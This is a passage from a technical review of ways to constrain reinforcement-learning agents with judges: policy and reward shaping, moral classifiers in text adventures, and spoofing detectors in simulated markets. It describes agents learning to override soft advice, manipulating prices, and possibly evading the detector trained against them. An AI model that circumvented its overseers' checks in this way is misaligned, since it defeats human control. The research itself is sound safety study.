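In *The Actor-Advisor*, the adviser gives each action a probability before the agent acts, and the agent multiplies these probabilities by its own. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust action probabilities directly instead of learning them through Q-values. They require the agent's actions to come from the policy being trained, so outside changes to the probabilities can make learning diverge. *The Actor-Advisor* solves this by treating the product of the two policies as the policy to train.

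An agent can therefore learn to cancel soft advice. If the advice gives the forbidden step 5% and the permitted step 95%, the agent only has to raise its own odds for the forbidden step by a factor of 19, and the task reward in the maze favors doing so. The paper presents this as an advantage when the adviser may be wrong about the task, but it is a weakness when following a rule reduces the agent's reward.

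If the adviser gives an action a probability of 0, the agent cannot override it, because the adviser's probability is multiplied by the agent's own. In *The Actor-Advisor*, a designer can ban actions this way to make a robot turn away from the edge of a table. However, if the advice leaves only one action in a state, the update for that state is zero, so the agent does not learn how to act there without the adviser. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies policy shaping only after training, when the agent can no longer learn to work around it.

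### Subtracting from the value of flagged actions

A judge that flags individual actions allows a simpler correction. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues train agents to play text adventures and subtract a constant from the Q-value of any action that a classifier considers immoral:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10, if the classifier's score for a exceeds a threshold

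Other actions keep their values. In the maze, flagging the short route changes the comparison from 7 against 3 to −3 against 3. The correction works even before the agent has learned anything, when the values are −10 and 0. An agent with a 10-point penalty in its reward learns about the penalty only by entering the forbidden cell, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the first visit lowers its estimate by only 1.1 points. Random exploration can still pick a flagged action unless the designer prevents this.

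Like a penalty, the constant has to exceed the 4-point gap. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10 because in their games it effectively bans flagged actions. But if the judge flags every available action, all the values fall by 10 and the agent chooses as it would have without the judge.

The timing of the flag also matters. Suppose the judge flags only the step into the forbidden cell, the second step of the short route. Standard Q-learning still values the first step at 7, because its update uses the best next action without the subtraction. The agent takes that step and then compares entering the cell, now worth 8 − 10 = −2, with going back to the start, worth −1 + 7 = 6. It goes back, chooses the short route again and repeats this indefinitely. SARSA avoids this loop because it updates with the action the agent takes next. The value of the first step then falls each time the agent goes back,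 until the clean route is the better choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 10 times the classifier's score from every action's value, with no threshold. Two harmless actions with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 then receive penalties 2 points apart, so noise in the scores reorders actions that are all permitted. Without the threshold, the agents completed 3.08% of the games on average instead of 3.64%, and their immoral actions, weighted by severity, rose from 1.90 to 2.42 per episode.

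Policy shaping scores an action before its consequences are known. The classifier in these experiments receives only "I" followed by the proposed action, so "I press the button" gets the same score whether the button rings a bell or floods a room. Reward shaping can score the action after the game has reported what happened. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage of reward shaping and suggest combining the two methods, although policy shaping reduced immoral actions more in their tests.

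Policy shaping also takes more computation, because the judge has to score every candidate action at each step, while a judge that supplies a reward scores only the action taken. The judge also has to stay in place after training. If the agent's underlying Q-values don't reflect the correction, removing the judge restores the preference for the short route.

### A judge trained on a children's comic

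Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a classifier that earlier work had trained on the text of *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well, so each panel comes with a label. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text. Al Nahian and colleagues call behaviour "normative" if it conforms to a society's expectations, and they wanted to know whether the classifier could guide an agent in situations that the comic never showed.

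They built three small text-based worlds, each with a different relation between the task and good behaviour:

| World | Task | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Playground World | Collect sports gear, join a team meeting and go out to play | None: the agent can earn the full reward without helping or annoying anyone |
| Superhero World | Question an informant and stop a bank robbery | Beating the informant and shooting the robber is shorter than doing favours and persuading |
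| Clerk World | Find and stamp forms in a post office | Each time the agent helps someone, it loses the reward for one form |

The classifier takes ordinary sentences as input, and a researcher who wrote them could bias the result. Fifty crowd workers therefore described how a person in the agent's role would carry out each action. Al Nahian and colleagues kept three descriptions per action, and the program picked one at random for each judgement.

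### Why a sum of rewards is hard to tune

Al Nahian and colleagues argue against simply adding the classifier's score to the task reward, because the two may have different scales. They say the agent may then pursue one at the expense of the other, or settle on a compromise in which it neither completes the task nor behaves well.

The range of workable weights can be narrow, as the maze shows. If the judge adds w for each step it approves and subtracts w for each step it disapproves, the short route, with two approved steps and one disapproved step, earns 7 + w. The clean route earns 3 + 7w, so it wins if w is above 0.67. But each extra approved step loses 1 point and gains w, so if w is above 1, the agent earns the most by taking approved steps forever and never finishing. Only weights between 0.67 and 1 produce an agent that follows the rule and finishes. If the clean route were 100 steps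 longer than the short one instead of 4, the weight would have to be between 0.98 and 1.

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that policy shaping works better than summing, but none of the agents in their reported results uses a sum. All three use multiplication. In the formulas below, N is the classifier's score for "normative" and M is its score for "non-normative":

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by N.
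- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by N − M, so a reward earned through bad behaviour can become negative.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and multiplies the agent's own score for each action by N − M before it chooses.

Multiplying the reward by the classifier's score has no effect when the reward is 0, as it is for most actions. The classifier can therefore influence GG-pos and GG-mix only at steps where the environment gives a reward.

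Advise multiplies the agent's action probabilities, but GG-shaped multiplies the raw scores from which the agent calculates them. These scores can be negative, which can reverse the correction. Suppose the agent scores the short route 2 and the clean route 1, which gives the short route a probability of 73%. If N − M is −0.5 for the short route and 0.5 for the clean one, the new scores are −1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 18%. Scores of −1 and −2 also give the short route a probability of 73%, but the same judgements change them to 0.5 and −1, which raises the probability to 82%. Training might keep the scores in a range where this rarely happens, but Al Nahian and colleagues don't discuss it.

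### What the agents did

Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times in each world and compared it with a baseline that ignored the classifier. They report most results as curves and give a few numbers in the text.

In Playground World, every agent earned the maximum task reward. About 40% of the counted actions by GG-pos and GG-shaped were normative, while the baseline learned that such actions were unnecessary. Helping a teammate earns no task reward, so the formula for GG-pos does not explain why it learned to help.

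Superhero World is the most similar to the maze, because its shorter solution breaks the rule. All the agents again reached the maximum reward. The baseline came to favour violence, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route. GG-shaped took peaceful actions more than half the time, but not consistently. Al Nahian and colleagues found that the classifier misclassified some descriptions of peaceful actions, so the same action could rank high at one step and low at the next. A reward term averages such errors over many visits, but policy shaping applies each one immediately.

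The ranking changed in Clerk World, where helping people always reduces reward. The baseline earned the most but helped no one, and GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped either. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. According to their formulas, it was zero, because the classifier's output multiplies the task reward and helping earns none. GG-shaped took two to six times as many normative actions but earned only about 40% of the highest task score. Scaling the classifier's output would shift the balance between normative actions and task score.

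The measure of good behaviour limits what these results show about violations. Al Nahian and colleagues divide the number of normative actions by the total number of normative and task actions, and define "normative" as any action that is outside the shortest solution and does not make the quest fail. Taken literally, this definition would count interrupting a teammate in Playground World as normative, so for Superhero World they compared normative with non-normative actions instead. Clerk World has no forbidden actions, so its results concern helpfulness. Superhero World is therefore the only clear test of whether the classifier reduces rule-breaking, and both agents with a modified reward did better there than the agent with policy shaping.

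The classifier's judgements were also weaker than its accuracy on the comic suggests. These are its average confidences over the crowd workers' descriptions:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Prompt a surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
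| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On average, the classifier approved of mocking other children, although a playground is the setting most like the comic. It rated shooting the robbers slightly better than prompting them to surrender, and it disapproved of walking south. Beating the informant was the only violent act in the table that it rated non-normative, and only by a small margin.

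### Wording, norms and scale

Some of the problem comes from how people describe actions. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix in Superhero World separately with each of the three sets of descriptions, keeping the world itself the same. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, it learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones because the classifier mislabeled some of those descriptions.

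Newer language models still have a related weakness. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous moral scenarios. Further training made the model more consistent, reducing this rate to 6.6%, but lowered its accuracy on fables with a clear moral from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Even a classifier that learned the comic's norms perfectly would reflect one society at one time. Al Nahian and colleagues describe their classifier as a model of generic Western norms, warn that norms change, and advise against using it in real settings. They also point out that reversing the sign of its output would train an agent to misbehave. In principle, a designer can replace it with a classifier for another society, but suitable collections of text to train one are rare.

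The comic also gives little explanation of why an action is wrong. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) published 1,387 texts from the strip in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* and tried to add the social principle behind each action. They asked 150 crowd workers to label 400 examples, and the workers' agreement score was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Workers often chose different principles for the same action, partly because one action can involve several. Sagar's *Patronus* replaces the single moral score in policy shaping with five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

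The three worlds are also very small, with 12 locations by Hendrycks and colleagues' count, compared with 1,838 in their own games. The agents choose from a list of possible actions and can recognise each state by the names of its location and objects, so they don't have to understand the text. They can also visit the same few situations thousands of times, so the classifier's random errors can average out in a reward term, whereas an agent in a large game may meet a situation only once.

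## Oracle labels against a learned judge in text adventures

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a learned judge in much larger games than Al Nahian and colleagues' three worlds, and ran the same agent with perfect labels for comparison. Their benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, consists of 25 text adventures by Infocom. The player types a command such as "kill lizard" or "tie rope to chest", and the game describes the result and sometimes awards points.

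### The labels

A team of graduate and undergraduate students learned the programming language of the games and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked the lines at which something morally relevant happens. When the agent's command triggers a marked line, the benchmark reports a label with three parts:

- the valence, which is good or bad
- who the action affects, either the agent itself or others, including animals and the surroundings
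- the degree, from 1 to 3

Killing a person has degree 3, theft and injury have degree 2, and trespassing has degree 1. A failed attempt counts one degree lower than the completed act, with a minimum of 1. The students labelled an action as bad if it had any bad aspect, even if a good outcome might outweigh it.

The task reward often favours actions labelled as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues had experts write a walkthrough for each game that reaches the full score directly, with few unnecessary bad actions. Even so, 17.2% of the actions that earn points on these walkthroughs are immoral. One game awards 3 points for squeezing a lizard to death. Torturing a princess and ruffling some leaves both carry a 10-point penalty.

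Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels only for evaluation, so the results of training with them as an oracle are an upper bound on what a better judge could achieve.

The ceiling depends on whose labels count as correct. Hendrycks and colleagues had two annotators independently label 42 scenarios from three games. The annotators always agreed on the valence and on who was affected, and their full labels matched 95% of the time. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower agreement from crowd workers, who judged 210 labelled situations after reading the 15 preceding turns. The workers agreed with the benchmark's valence 67% of the time and with the full label 24% of the time. They also disagreed with each other, with an agreement score for valence of 0.30 out of 1. The oracle therefore applies one rubric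 perfectly, but ordinary readers would dispute about a third of its labels for whether an action is good or bad.

Agents tend to get stuck near the beginning of these games, so Hendrycks and colleagues start them at five points, after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the expert's walkthrough. With these starting points, an unshaped agent encountered 240% more distinct labelled scenarios.

The immorality score adds up the degrees of all harm to others in an episode, so one murder counts as much as three trespasses. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns.

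### Four corrections of the same agent

The agent uses a language model trained on transcripts of people playing other games to propose a set of commands, and a second network to estimate their Q-values. Training lasts 15,000 steps, with at most 100 actions per episode. The judge is RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with moral labels.

Reward shaping subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, and policy shaping subtracts 10 from the Q-value of each flagged command before the agent chooses. These are averages over all games and starting points for the last 50 episodes of training:

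| Correction | Source of labels | Immorality per episode | Reduction | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | – | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping | Judge | 2.15 | 31% | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping | Oracle | 1.26 | 60% | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Judge | 1.90 | 39% | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Oracle | 0.13 | 96% | 3.52% |

Policy shaping by the judge also lowered the rate of immoral actions at every stage of training. When the oracle shaped the policy, few immoral actions remained, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the agent could not avoid most of them. About a third of the total came from one game, *The Witness*.

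The paper's text overstates the judge's benefit compared with its tables. The reported reduction in immorality from policy shaping is 64%, with lower scores in 23 of the 25 games. In the tables, the average fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and the score fell in 22 games and rose in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*. The 64% probably comes from dividing the drop by 1.90 instead of 3.13.

The average also depends heavily on two games. The immorality score fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. These two games account for just over half of the total reduction. In the other 23 games, the judge reduced immorality by 26%. Hendrycks and colleagues' tables do not show how much results vary between runs, so small differences in single games may be chance. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), a study of agents with different personality traits in the same games, reports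 standard deviations over three runs.

The gap between the judge and the oracle is large, but the judge's mistakes may not explain all of it. The judge receives only the command's wording, while the oracle, as Sagar describes it, scores the state the command would lead to, so even a more accurate judge would miss some harm.

The judge is also not very accurate. It was right 63.4% of the time on a hard set of test questions from ETHICS. To test it in the games, Hendrycks and colleagues generated 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs. Given one harmful and one harmless command, the judge scores the harmful one higher 72.5% of the time. The researchers set its threshold so that it flags 10% of harmless commands. If the scores for harmful and harmless commands follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about a third of the harmful ones.

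### Half a point against ten

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that reward shaping is less effective than policy shaping. With oracle labels the difference is about tenfold, 1.26 for reward shaping against 0.13 for policy shaping. But the experiment changes both where the correction is applied and how strong it is (0.5 for reward shaping, 10 for policy shaping).

In the two-route maze, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the short route's return from 7 to 6.5, still well above the clean route's 3, so the agent keeps breaking the rule however good the labels are. A correction of 10 makes the clean route better, whether it applies to the reward or to the choice of action. In the games, an agent that loses half a point for killing the lizard still gains 2.5.

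A small penalty does little to deter a harmful command, even one that earns no reward. Ammanabrolu and colleagues' agent, which uses a similar network, chooses commands with probabilities that rise exponentially with their Q-values. If Hendrycks and colleagues' agent does the same, and a harmful and a harmless command are otherwise worth the same, a 0.5-point difference in Q-value would lower the chance of picking the harmful one from 50% to 38%, and a 10-point difference would lower it to about 1 in 22,000.

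Policy shaping has an advantage at any strength because it acts before the agent has tried the action. The experiment would have to test several strengths of each correction to separate this advantage from the effect of the larger correction. With the learned judge, the two methods scored 2.15 and 1.90, and reward shaping had the lower immorality in 7 of the 25 games. This suggests that where the correction is applied may matter less than the oracle results imply. A stronger correction cannot help with violations that the judge misses.

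### Why a threshold beat the judge's raw score

Hendrycks and colleagues' agents did better when the program flagged commands that scored above 0.39 than when it subtracted 10 times the raw score from every command's value.

Besides reordering harmless commands, the raw score can make the penalties for harmful and harmless commands too similar. If a harmless command scores 0.35 and a harmful one 0.45, they lose 3.5 and 4.5 points, a difference of only 1 point. The agent will still prefer the harmful command if it expects to earn 2 points more from it. With the threshold, the harmless command loses nothing and the harmful one loses 10 points.

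A threshold also has a drawback, since a harmful command that scores 0.38 receives no penalty and a harmless one that scores 0.40 is effectively banned. False alarms do little damage when the agent has many alternatives. If a state offers 30 harmless commands and the judge flags 3, 27 remain. The damage is greater if the judge flags the one command that solves a puzzle, because the same error will recur on every attempt.

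The threshold version had lower immorality in 18 of the 25 games, but about two-thirds of its overall advantage came from *Deadline*, *Moonmist* and *Suspect*. In *Deadline*, using the raw scores led to higher immorality (6.26) than using no correction (4.52).

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the benchmark's labels to set the threshold, choosing the value that flags 10% of harmless commands. Because this is a single number, it probably gave the judge little unfair advantage, but a designer without labels would have to guess it. For methods that need tuning on the labels, they recommend using five of the games.

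They also tried a judge trained to estimate how pleasant a scenario is, with a threshold chosen in the same way. It was worse than the main judge at recognising harmful commands, and immorality was higher, at 2.44 against 1.90. For actions of degree 3, however, its score was lower, at 0.040 per episode against 0.054. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a 34% reduction, but it is 26%, and they again seem to have divided by the smaller number. A designer who cares mainly about the worst violations might therefore choose a judge that looks worse on average, although such actions were so rare in these runs that the difference may not be reliable.

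### What completion below 4% can show

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the agent can behave better without sacrificing performance. Completion hardly changed in their tables, but an agent that earns less than 4% of the available points rarely reaches the situations where breaking a rule would raise its score.

The random agent, which picks from the same proposed commands but learns nothing, had an immorality score of 2.75 and a completion of 0.88%. Compared with this agent, training on the task reward quadrupled completion and raised immorality by only 14%. The rise in immorality came from *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, the random agent had an average immorality score of 2.60 and the trained agent 2.53.

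Most of the violations therefore happened because the language model proposed harmful commands and the reward gave the agent no reason to avoid them. The agent can usually avoid harm in these games without a detour, so a small incentive is enough, as in Wu and Lin's room full of babies. This explains how the judge could help even though it catches only a third of violations and flags a tenth of harmless steps. Penalties from such a judge would never make the maze agent follow the rule, because that requires a longer route.

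The expert walkthroughs reach the full score with an average immorality of 14.12, or about 0.14 for each percent of completion. At that rate, the unshaped agent would have had an immorality score of about 0.5 for completing 3.68%, but it had 3.13. In *Deadline*, the expert earns every point without harming anyone, while the unshaped agent scored 4.52 for immorality and completed less than 2% of the game. The agents earned most of their points early in an episode but kept doing harm at a nearly constant rate. Stopping sooner would have reduced immorality with little loss of points, but policy shaping still did better than an unshaped agent that stopped early.

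In *Zork I*, avoiding immoral actions appears to conflict with completing the game. Ammanabrolu and colleagues use it as their example because the agent earns points for breaking into a house and stealing things. The expert walkthrough has an immorality score of 34. Policy shaping by the oracle reduced the agent's immorality score from 4.84 to 0.06, but completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57%. Reward shaping by the oracle also lowered completion, to 3.43%. The benchmark's average doesn't show this drop because completion rose in other games, such as *Zork III*.

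Language models now get much further in these games without any reinforcement learning on them. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, gave the 25 games to a range of models with the instruction to finish the game, and summed the degrees of the harmful actions each model took. The models played from the beginning for up to 500 steps and could return to any earlier point. Phan and colleagues also ran several of them for 800 steps:

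| Model, without hints | Progress, 500 steps | Harm, 500 steps | Progress, 800 steps | Harm, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 17.2 | 41.2% | 26.2 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 18.7 | 35.7% | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 16.0 | 27.4% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 15.9 | 25.4% | 39.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 12.0 | 21.1% | 17.6 |

These numbers are not comparable with Hendrycks and colleagues' results because the episodes here are at least five times longer and progress is measured in checkpoints toward finishing a game instead of the game's points.

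In the table, harm grew more with time than with progress. In 300 extra steps, GPT-5 gained 3.4 percentage points of progress and added 9 to its harm score. When Phan and colleagues instead gave it the games' official hint booklets, it reached 70.0% progress in 500 steps with a harm score of 21.8, 4.6 higher than without them. With the hints, o3 doubled its progress to 60.4% and did slightly less harm. Capable players thus seem to do much of their harm while they are stuck, as the weaker agents did, which suggests that a correction could remove a good part of it with little loss of progress. None of these models had a correction, so it is still unknown how much progress an agent that can finish the games would lose through shaping.

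### Other corrections in the same games

Ammanabrolu and colleagues applied the correction earlier, in the model that proposes commands. Their judge is Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. Querying Delphi at every step would take too much computation, so they used it once, to weight the training examples for the proposal model, which is about a hundredth of Delphi's size. Each example's weight is proportional to 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in its context. A command with a P(bad) of 0.9 therefore has a tenth of the weight of a clearly harmless one. The agent then learns from the task reward alone, but it seldom receives harmful commands to choose from.

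They report that harmful behaviour was 25% less frequent and task performance 4% better than with strong earlier methods, including policy shaping. Their main measure ignores the degree of harm, because the crowd workers often disagreed about it, and includes harm to the agent itself. The 25% is therefore not comparable with the reductions in the first table, which are relative to an agent with no correction and count only harm to others.

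In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) train a moral policy separate from the task policy. While learning the task, the agent selects good runs from its past, and the moral policy learns to imitate them with an objective that also accounts for morality. The agent then chooses commands by combining the two policies. Shi and colleagues report better task performance and fewer immoral actions than earlier methods in various games.

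*Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns one person's moral values from a small amount of feedback, partly simulated and partly collected from real people. The researchers report improvements in both task performance and behaviour in a variety of games. Such feedback is closer to what a designer could have in practice than an oracle with a label for every action, and learning from it avoids imposing one rubric on everybody.

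Sagar's *Patronus* instead builds more detailed labels on top of the benchmark's own. The language model Qwen3-14B used the description of each scenario the students had marked to classify which of five moral concerns the scenario upheld or violated. Sagar then shaped the Q-values as in the oracle method. The nominal strength is again 10, but the standard version divides it equally among the five concerns, so a command that violates only one of them loses 2 points.

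The experiment covered five games and 10,000 training steps, and reran two of Hendrycks and colleagues' agents:

| Agent | Completion | Violations per 1% of completion |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 6.55% | 0.09 |
| Policy shaping by the judge | 5.00% | 0.10 |
| Policy shaping by the five-part labels | 6.29% | 0.03 |

The second row is a reason for caution about the original result. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tables, the judge raised average completion on these five games from 6.2% to 6.9% and lowered immorality by 16%. In Sagar's rerun, it lowered completion and did not reduce violations relative to the agent's progress. The completion figures are roughly comparable because the formula and starting points are the same. Sagar counts violations by the new labels and ignores their degree, so the violation figures can't be compared.

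The third row compares an oracle of sorts with a learned judge, so the oracle's advantage is unsurprising. The same labels are also used both to steer the agent and to score it, so errors in the labels don't show up in the scores. Sagar checked 150 of the labels, agreed completely with 70.7% and rejected 19.3% outright. The language model's three separate labelling runs had agreed very closely, so it was making the same mistakes each time.

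One of these mistakes changed the agents' behaviour in *Enchanter*. When a player tries to enter a dangerous area, the game stops them and prints a warning, which the language model labelled as an act of care by the player. Because good labels raise a command's value in this method, the agents could earn credit for walking towards danger, and one version did so repeatedly. Without *Enchanter*, almost all of the apparent good behaviour disappears, but the reduction in violations remains, at 0.02 against 0.06 for the unshaped agent.

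Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, object to policy shaping itself because it subtracts a constant from a flagged command's score and ignores what the command leads to. The agent may therefore refuse a slightly bad action and end up where only worse ones are available. Their agent has a second network that predicts the violations that will follow from each command. This network learns from the oracle's labels, reduced to 0 for moral and 1 for immoral. The prediction is multiplied by a penalty weight λ. After each step, λ rises by a small fraction of the amount by which predicted violations exceed a set limit, or falls if they are below it.

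Li and colleagues show their results as curves for a few games, with three runs each. In *Zork I* and *The Witness*, the unconstrained agent could earn more points but committed more immoral actions. In *Suspect*, the constrained agent behaved better and earned as many points. Li and colleagues use the same measures as Hendrycks and colleagues but a different learning algorithm, so only the comparison between their own agents isolates the effect of the constraint.

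They also compared starting weights of 5 and 10 with an oracle subtracting a fixed 5 or 10. The choice between 5 and 10 made less difference to their agent, and they attribute this to its ability to adjust the weight, λ. But the learning rate for λ is 0.0001 and training lasts at most 15,000 steps, so even if predicted violations exceeded the limit by 1 at every step, λ would rise by only 1.5. An agent that started at 5 would finish at 6.5, still far below one that started at 10. The small difference probably has more to do with the prediction of later violations, or with both weights already being large enough, than with adjustment during training.

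## Violations that appear only over a sequence of actions

Some rules can't be enforced by labelling single actions. Buying shares, offering to buy more, withdrawing the offers and selling are each legal on their own, but a stock trader who does them in a certain order is manipulating the market.

This kind of manipulation is spoofing, which US law defines as making a bid or an offer while intending to withdraw it before any trade takes place. A typical spoofer owns some shares and places large bids (offers to buy) just below the current best bid. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells to them at the higher price and cancels the false bids. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gives two sequences that contain the same actions:

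| Sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | buy | bid | bid | bid | sell | cancel | cancel | cancel |
| Not spoofing | bid | cancel | sell | bid | bid | buy | cancel | cancel |

Both rows contain one purchase, one sale, three bids and three cancellations. If each kind of action carries a fixed penalty, both sequences receive the same total penalty, so no choice of penalties can discourage the first more than the second.

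Limits on single actions have the same weakness. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that rejects one order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots at the same price, because it checks each order separately. A cap on the trader's total open orders closes this gap.

The legal definition also depends on intent, which no program can determine from a list of orders. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, noted in its 2013 guidance that Congress had written an intent requirement into the clause. Byrd suggests that an agent that learns to spoof by accident may therefore not break current law, but argues that designers should prevent it anyway. To do so, they need a definition based only on the orders.

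### A detector trained on a scripted spoofer

Public market data is anonymous, so it doesn't show which orders came from the same trader. Byrd therefore simulated a market with about a thousand simple traders, including ten fast ones that predict prices from the list of open orders. Byrd added a program written to spoof and recorded each trader's actions in blocks of 20, labelling a block as spoofing if that program had produced it. This gave 2.6 million labelled blocks, 3.2% of them spoofing.

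A neural network learned to recognise the spoofing blocks by whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On about half a million blocks kept out of training, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

These results cover one scripted program among simple traders. Because the labels record which trader acted, the network could learn any behaviour that identifies the program, even one unrelated to spoofing. A similar network whose only input was whether each action placed or cancelled an order missed just 18 spoofing blocks, so the program's pattern of cancelling may have been enough to identify it. Byrd also tested the detector on two new scripted traders, a spoofer and an honest trader. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spoofer scored 0.842 on average and the honest trader scored 0.000, so the detector recognised a second version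 of the strategy.

### An agent that learns to spoof

Byrd then replaced the scripted trader with a Q-learning agent. The agent observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had open orders. It could buy, sell, wait, place bids below the market price, and refresh or cancel those bids. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange.

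Nothing in the reward encouraged spoofing, but after ten simulated days of training the agent had an average detector score of 0.755 and profits similar to those of the scripted spoofers. Another agent, which could only buy, sell or wait, scored almost exactly 0 and earned about $400 a day.

More recent work supports the finding that profit alone can lead an agent to manipulate prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent that had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only from how its own trades moved the price. At moderate volatility, the agent found profitable manipulation without knowing how the simulated market set prices. When prices were very volatile, neither the agent nor the other methods they tested could find profitable manipulation. Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn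 to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will spoof and reported that conditions on Nasdaq favour spoofing.

### Two corrections from one score

Byrd used the detector's score Θ to correct the agent in two ways. Reward shaping multiplies the profit from a sale by one minus the score for the last 20 actions:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

The formula applies only to profitable sales. If it also applied to losses, the agent would be penalized less for a failed attempt at spoofing than for a loss of the same size from honest trading.

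This correction can reduce the profit from spoofing to zero but can't make it negative. The scripted spoofer earned $48,627 a day, and the scripted honest trader earned $517. If every sale had the same score and there were no losses, honest trading would pay better than spoofing only at a score above 0.989. At the spoofer's average score of 0.842, spoofing would still earn about $7,700 a day, 15 times as much as honest trading.

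For policy shaping, the program adds each possible next action to the agent's recent history and asks the detector to score the result. It then multiplies the action's Q-value before the agent chooses:

P(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)[1 − Θ(a)]) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)[1 − Θ(a′)])

As with Al Nahian and colleagues' formula, the effect of this one can reverse when the agent's values are negative, because multiplying a negative number by a fraction raises it toward zero. In the table, the agent chooses between a flagged action with Θ = 0.9 and a harmless one with Θ = 0. The last column shows an alternative that multiplies each action's probability by 1 − Θ and then rescales the probabilities.

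| Q-value, flagged action | Q-value, harmless action | Chance of flagged action, uncorrected | Byrd's formula | Probability multiplied instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 31% | 21% |
| −1 | −2 | 73% | 87% | 21% |
| −2 | −1 | 27% | 69% | 4% |

In the last row, the agent already preferred the harmless action, and the correction makes it prefer the flagged one. Byrd's agent has negative values wherever it expects losses or fees to exceed profits. The trained agents earned large profits, so most of their values were probably positive and the reversal may have been rare. It could still happen to an agent in a losing position.

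A second weakness is that a spoof's actions stay in the 20-action history for a while afterward, so the detector may flag every possible next action. If two actions with values of 2 and 1 both score 0.9, their values become 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent chooses almost at random.

### Profit and spoofing after correction

Byrd reports these averages:

| Trader | Detector score | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
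| Scripted, honest | 0.000 | $517 |
| Scripted, spoofing | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Agent that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 |
| Agent with all actions, no correction | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Agent with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Agent with policy shaping | 0.043 | $21,871 |

Both corrections lowered the detector score by at least 90% and left the agent with about a third of its uncorrected profit. They also removed the uncorrected agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accepted its false bids.

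The loss of profit is less certain. The uncorrected agent's $61,764 comes from runs with bids of 2,500 shares. It earned $120,997 with bids of 1,500 shares and $23,644 with bids of 750. Byrd doesn't state the bid size for the corrected agents, so the corrections may have cost them most of their profit or very little of it.

The larger problem is that the same detector guided training and measured the result. Byrd acknowledges this and equates spoofing with a high score. The trading results give some reason to doubt that measure. The fast traders, who are the main victims of spoofing, lost an average of about $85,000 a day when a corrected agent was in the market, compared with less than $1,800 when an honest trader was. The corrected agents also earned about 40 times as much as the honest traders. They may have found a legitimate strategy that needs the extra actions, or they may still have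 been manipulating prices in a way the detector missed.

Training against a detector can teach an agent to avoid detection instead of giving up the behaviour. In experiments by Nandi and colleagues, automated searches found trading schedules that the written conduct rules failed to flag. A learned detector caught all 2,400 tested episodes from these searches, but it also flagged 15% of sessions by a large trader with a legitimate strategy.

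### Adding the rule's memory to the observation

The corrected reward for Byrd's agent depends on its last 20 actions, which the agent doesn't observe. The same sale in the same observed state can therefore earn a reward of the full profit or a tenth of it, and the agent can learn only an average of the two.

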